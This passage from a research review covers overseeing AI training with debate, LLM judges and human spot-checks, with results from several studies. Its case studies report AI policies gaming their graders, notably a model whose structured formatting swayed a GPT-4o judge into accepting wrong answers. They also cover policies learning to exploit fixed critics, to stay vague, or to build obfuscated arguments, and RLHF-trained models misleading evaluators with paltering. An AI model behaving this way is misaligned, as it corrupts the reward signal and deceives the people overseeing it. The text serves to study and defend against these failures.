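If the benefit comes from having any opponent, developers could skip the trouble of training one. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this with best-of-N sampling in place of reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker Qwen model judged them. The researchers could then optimize each side as much or as little as they liked, approximating

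$$\max_{a}\;\min_{c}\; J(a, c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after reading criticism $c$. The proposer picks the solution that best survives the critic's most damaging criticism. At more than 52,000 replies and about $500 per question, they could afford only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. With a critic added, solutions with higher scores were also more often correct. But picking the most damaging of ten criticisms worked no better, on average, than using an ordinary one. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Giving the proposer as much room to think as the whole debate would have used helped less than debate on programming and puzzles, and more on formal proofs.

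A follow-up comment on the post adds that averaging the extra criticisms, instead of picking the most damaging one, does help because it reduces the noise in the judge's score. The plain version of the test therefore mixed this noise reduction with the smaller effect of making the critic more adversarial, and only the smaller effect is relevant to the case for debate training.

A stronger critic did help on some questions, usually by finding an input on which the program fails. In one problem, a walker moves at random on a tree until every point has been visited, and the program must compute the expected number of steps. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak criticism, the critic tried a small tree with two branches, calculated 6 steps, found that the formula gave the same answer, and could only say that the formula was probably wrong anyway. The judge still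 gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger criticism, the critic tried the same tree, calculated 4 steps and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true answer for that tree is 5. The stronger criticism used a case that proves the formula wrong, but its calculation for that case was also wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict from an unsound argument. If the formula had given 5, the same criticism would have appeared to refute a correct result.

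Arcadia's finding seems to conflict with that of Kenton and colleagues, who report that critics not trained alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. Those experiments were preliminary, but a plausible reason for the difference is the amount of optimization. Choosing among ten solutions is mild optimization and gives the policy no chance to learn a critic's habits, whereas over a long training run the policy can learn to exploit a critic that never changes. In RLAC, for example, a fixed critic's tests exposed fewer real errors as the policy adapted to them. Arcadia's sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

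### When the judge benefits from criticism

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic helps. Their critic could agree with the proposer, and they trained neither of the two. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its F1 on correct answers and its F1 on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are correct.

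In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal first tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, then added three more pairs on mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairs, depending on what the judge saw.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Answer and author's defense | Answer and one criticism | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
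| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
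| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The researchers count debate as a success in five of these rows because they compare it with the author's defense, which made all three judges worse on mathematics. But a judge in ordinary training sees only the answer. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding one criticism raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four rows and changed it by less than 3 points in the others. Further speeches added almost nothing.

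Where criticism helped on programming and logic, it did so mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, which is the improvement a developer most wants from a training judge. Compared with the author's defense, debate cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for criticism to help a judge. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just repeating it. They based the second condition on reading transcripts. When gpt-oss-20b correctly judged a program without seeing a criticism, it had worked through the program in 67% of cases. When it also saw a criticism, it did so in only 16%, while the judges that benefited from criticism kept checking.

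The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In the first five pairs, the two conditions always held together or failed together, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The transcript figures also cover only correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues later found that Qwen3.5-35B, one of the successful judges, had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are presumably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

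A commenter on their post objected that a critic who may agree isn't an adversary, and that this is just a more elaborate way of grading. The objection matters for training because a critic's opinion is informative only if the critic sometimes says an answer is right. By the end of the DeepMind experiment, Bob had nearly stopped doing so. A judge that only follows its critic would then reject almost everything. The first of Elasky's conditions is therefore likely to fail during adversarial training, and the main protection left is the judge's willingness to check.

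### From mathematics to contested arguments

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a definite answer, because the researchers needed an answer key to measure the result. Such questions also suit debate unusually well, because a dispute can narrow to something a weak judge may be able to check, such as one line of algebra in a proof or one input to a program.

Suppose instead that a policy writes that rents in a city rose because the vacancy rate fell to 2.1%, and the critic replies that the rate was 4%. The judge then has two unsupported numbers instead of one. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker solved this problem for stories. Access to housing statistics could similarly settle the vacancy rate, but not whether its fall made rents rise.

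Arguments should be easier to judge than mathematics problems in one respect. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Exposing a faulty step didn't settle that, because a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. If the goal is to judge soundness, exposing one false premise that the conclusion depends on is enough to show that the argument is unsound.

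Even sound arguments about public policy have real weaknesses. An honest critic can nearly always object that the data cover only a few years, or that a new employer moved to town at the same time. One real error refutes a mathematical proof, but in a policy argument the judge has to weigh the objection, and models learn to exploit that kind of judgment. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They admit that people often judge such arguments badly.

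A harsh critic may also do more damage in this setting, because a model can avoid criticism by being vague. Alice couldn't do this, since every solution had to end in a definite answer. A model writing about rent control could make fewer claims and qualify all of them. The critic would then have little to attack, but readers wouldn't learn much from the argument.

The judge's own beliefs are another obstacle. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, in which case no reply from the opponent will correct a falsehood the judge already believes. Zahraei and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. If the judge is wrong about rent control, for example, an opponent who is right may still lose, and training then teaches both debaters to agree with the judge.

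A debater can also make a false argument so long and complicated that neither side can locate the flaw, even though the critic has good reason to think there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game, called prover-estimator debate, to deal with it. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. A critic who knows that one of ten claims is false, but not which, can give each of them 90%. The method works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. If one claim in a thousand is false, the honest estimate for each is 99.9%, and the two sides are disputing only the 0.1 percentage points between that and certainty.

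Kenton and colleagues want to try debate next on tasks without answer keys, and suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but could miss tricks that work on both models, like those that Liu and colleagues' policies learned.

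## Human checks on a sample of verdicts

Even a stronger model kept out of training may be vulnerable to the same exploits as the judge, so developers still need people to read some of the arguments. People can read only a small sample, and the right sample depends on its purpose. A developer looking for exploits should read the suspicious outputs, but a sample of those would make average quality look much lower than it is.

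| Purpose | Which outputs to check | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that scores and quality have parted | Those most likely to be bad, such as ones whose scores jumped | A few dozen |
| Estimating the share of sound arguments | A random sample from the current policy | 300, for a margin of about 6 points |
| Deciding when to stop training | Random samples from successive versions of the policy | 90 per version to see a 20-point fall, 1,400 to see a 5-point fall |
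| Supplying new labels for the judge | Varied errors that fooled it | About 1,000 pairs in Bukharin and colleagues' experiment |

The figures for stopping assume that 70% of arguments are sound at the start, and give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Asking the same questions each time should reduce these figures somewhat. A developer who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. After one bad result, it therefore makes sense to check more arguments before stopping.

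### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose people check 300 random arguments and find none unsound. If 1% of all arguments were unsound, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, if the checks again find none unsound, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

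This assumes that the checkers catch every unsound argument. If they miss 60% of them, a true rate of 10% appears as 4%, and a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above 2.5%. False alarms raise the measured rate. If the same checkers also reject 5% of sound arguments, they will report 8.5% instead of 4%. A developer needs to know both error rates and can measure them by hiding arguments of known quality among the ordinary ones.

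### A jump at step 400

A few checks are enough to find widespread hacking. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case found by accident in one of 16 training runs. Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, while GPT-4o graded its answers against the correct ones. After about 400 steps with little change, the share of answers marked correct on SimpleQA, a question set kept out of training, jumped from about 5% to 95%.

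None of the other runs did this, and Su thought the jump too sudden to be real learning. A simple search for the reference answer in each response confirmed the suspicion. Among 150 responses from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. About 85% of the responses marked correct did not contain it. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the table shows that it is a share of all responses. The post also doesn't explain why the pass rate here is so far below 95%.)

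Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. It gave 95–97% of them the same grade every time, which ruled out random error. Su read the responses by hand and found a distinctive format, with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite other models' responses in a more structured style without changing the answers. The untrained model's pass rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This is good evidence that format swayed the judge, although Su doesn't report checking whether the rewriting had corrected any answers.

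The separate test questions did not reveal the hacking, because the same judge graded them. A person who checked just five of the accepted responses against the reference answers would almost certainly have found a wrong one. But Su investigated only because the jump was so abrupt and there were other runs to compare it with. A gradual rise might well have been mistaken for progress. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has seen no hacking since, though the old prompt had failed in only one of 16 runs.

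### Correcting the judge's average

A random sample of human checks can also correct the judge's scores on everything else. The method, called prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the checked ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

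$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(Y_j - \hat Y_j\big)$$

where $\hat Y$ is the judge's score, $Y$ is the human's, $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge scored, and $m$ is the number that people checked.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 arguments. People check another 300 and accept 58% of them, while the judge accepts 73% of the same 300. The judge's rate is 15 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 15 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55%. The human checks alone would have given 58%, but the judge's higher acceptance rate on the 300 suggests that they were slightly better than the rest.

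The correction can be a few points or more than fifty. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, annotators regraded 450 answers that the judge had already graded. They had the correct answers but could not see the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected 9 right ones, so it overstated accuracy by about 3 points. *PROBE* (2026) used a judge to decide whether AI agents had broken policy rules. The judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases and human annotators reported them in 20%, a correction of −57 points.

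The judge saves more human work when its scores predict human ratings better. Kim (2026) measures this in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* with $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores account for. If a study would need $n^*$ human ratings without a judge, it needs at least $n^*(1 - R^2)$ with one, however many outputs the judge scores. With $R^2$ at 0.7, a study that would have needed 200 human ratings still needs at least 60, and it needs 65 if the judge scores 2,000 outputs. With $R^2$ at 0.1, it needs at least 180.

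Reward hacking eliminates this saving. In the earlier example, 20% of arguments are sound, and the judge accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Its $R^2$ is only 0.06, and it falls to zero if training raises the acceptance rate on unsound arguments to 90%. The plain correction then gives a noisier estimate than the human ratings alone. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human ratings less well.

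Developers also need to remeasure the correction as training proceeds. Before training, the judge in this example accepts 66% of all arguments, so the correction is −46 points. Afterwards it accepts 90%, and the old correction would give 44% when the truth is still 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models with the same measured error rates can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but correcting both with shared error rates made Gemma look 22 or 33 points less accurate than Qwen, depending on the judge. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. A policy in training is in effect a new model every few hundred steps, so each estimate needs new human checks.

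Even an accurate correction fixes only the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded language models' answers to a Polish legal examination. It scored all of them higher than the examining committee had, and hardly distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. Subtracting a constant would correct the average, but a policy trained on the corrected scores would learn exactly what it would have learned from the original ones.

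### Choosing what to check

Checking arguments at random seems wasteful when the judge is probably right about most of them. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) check an output more often when the judge is more likely to be wrong about it, and divide each correction by the probability of that check. If an argument had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, its correction counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased, provided that every argument has some chance of being checked.

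In one test, where the expensive rater was a larger language model rather than a person, this method matched the precision of using only that rater for about 40% of the cost. On a set of questions with human labels, picking likely errors worked only slightly better than picking at random, because the cheap judge's confidence didn't vary much. Kim likewise finds modest savings, at most 12.9%, from checking more of the types of output on which the judge is less reliable.

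Using the judge's confidence to choose which verdicts to check is especially risky after optimization. Su's judge repeatedly gave the same wrong grades, so a developer who checked only uncertain verdicts would have missed many of the errors. Checking some verdicts at random guards against this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that selects mainly likely errors but draws 10% of its sample at random.

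Disagreement between judges can also help people choose which verdicts to check. For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, people checked 174 answers on which two judges disagreed and 64 on which they agreed. Checking answers on which the judges agree is the only way to find errors that both make.

Careful selection of new training labels may not be worth the effort. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four ways of choosing TikTok posts to label for training a hate speech detector, and none reliably beat random choice. Random choice may do worse for judges that a policy has learned to exploit, since Li and colleagues found that retraining on varied exploits worked far better than retraining on the most successful ones. Hand-picked failures can't also be used to estimate average quality unless the developer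 knows how likely each one was to be picked. The estimate also requires that the choice not depend on earlier human answers in ways the statistical method ignores. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume that it doesn't, though some newer ones allow it.

### Experts, crowds and long texts

Experts are well suited to checking a long argument, but they are slow and often disagree. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five specialists, mostly in computer science, to rank AI-written research reports. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes if the specialists also graded relevance, coverage and citations. When two specialists compared the same pair of reports, they agreed only 55% of the time, partly because it counted as disagreement if one called a tie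 and the other picked a winner. Some of the disagreement also seemed to arise because they wanted different things from a report.

Specialists agreed with an LLM judge less often on questions they knew better. Their combined grades matched the judge's on 67% of pairs when the questions were near their own field, and on 59% when they had written the questions themselves. When they reviewed their disagreements with the judge about relevance, they also accepted its verdict more often on the less familiar questions. With only 20 to 25 questions in each group, these differences could be partly due to chance. If they are real, a developer who picks checkers because they agree with the judge may choose the less knowledgeable ones.

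Experts struggle even with factual claims, which have right answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written reports on their own research topics. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. About four in five of the tests were false claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%.

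The specialists then reviewed the verdicts in which an AI fact-checker disagreed with the current label and gave evidence. After three rounds, with a stronger fact-checker each time, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the claims, since no group did this without AI help. The whole process took more than 400 hours for 944 claims. At that rate, 300 checks would take over 120 hours.

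Crowd workers can usefully check smaller pieces of text. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), they fact-checked single sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75% of the time and majority votes 81%, compared with 88% for an AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, majority votes were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89%. None of these studies gave experts and crowd workers the same task, so the figures can't show how much expertise helps.

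### Help that misleads

Showing checkers a persuasive explanation is the best-documented way to make their checking worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer.

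| Help | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. A miss rate of 60% is therefore realistic for checkers who read only a case for the answer. People who check an argument without its sources are in much the same position, because they too see only a case for its conclusion. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text, though the difference from the three paragraphs could have been due to chance.

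Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern. On sentences the AI was unsure about, showing workers its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69% to 73%. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. When the workers had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

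Simple software can do some of the tedious checking. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a tool that looks up a paper's references in online databases and leaves about 5 to 10 for a person to check. It finds references that may not exist, but it would pass a real source that doesn't support the claim. Tools that read the source are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that one such tool, CiteGuard, scored 68% on a test of matching claims to sources, close to the human score of 70%. Language models that couldn't search found only 16–17% of what they should have. Huang and colleagues' own fact-checker, which searches the wider literature, was right about 83% of claims, at $1.16 per claim.

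### Arguments that fool the checkers too

The main objection to spot checks is that a policy can learn to fool people as well as judges. Wen and colleagues' trained models misled time-pressed evaluators, even though their verdicts had played no part in the reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If the same things mislead both the checkers and the judge, the checks will confirm the judge's mistaken scores.

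Giving checkers more time should help, but none of these studies varied the time allowed, and Huang's specialists missed a great deal even though they didn't have the three-minute limit that Wen's readers had. There is better evidence for giving checkers the sources. In a direct comparison, Irons's participants accepted less than half as many wrong answers when they had the article as when they had an explanation.

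Checking claims one at a time makes the task smaller and prevents fluent prose from making a weak point seem stronger. A person can look up a figure without reading the rest of the argument. This catches made-up claims but not true claims used to mislead, so someone still has to judge the argument as a whole.

Another safeguard is to never use the checkers' verdicts as a reward, just as Zhou kept the answer key hidden from both policy and judge. Training then doesn't reward the policy for exploiting weaknesses that only the checkers have, though it can still reward exploiting those they share with the judge. This safeguard conflicts with using the verdicts as new labels, because a judge retrained on them will also learn the checkers' mistakes. Developers who want both need separate groups of checkers, one for labels and one for measuring quality. Even picking the best of 20 versions of a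 policy by the second group's verdicts favors versions that fool that group, though far less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

Hidden tests could show how bad the problem is, provided they resemble what a trained policy writes. Huang's false claims were ordinary claims that the researchers had altered, and no policy had been trained to make them convincing. A harder test would reuse arguments that fooled earlier checkers and that experts later exposed, but it still couldn't measure how often checkers miss errors that nobody has exposed.
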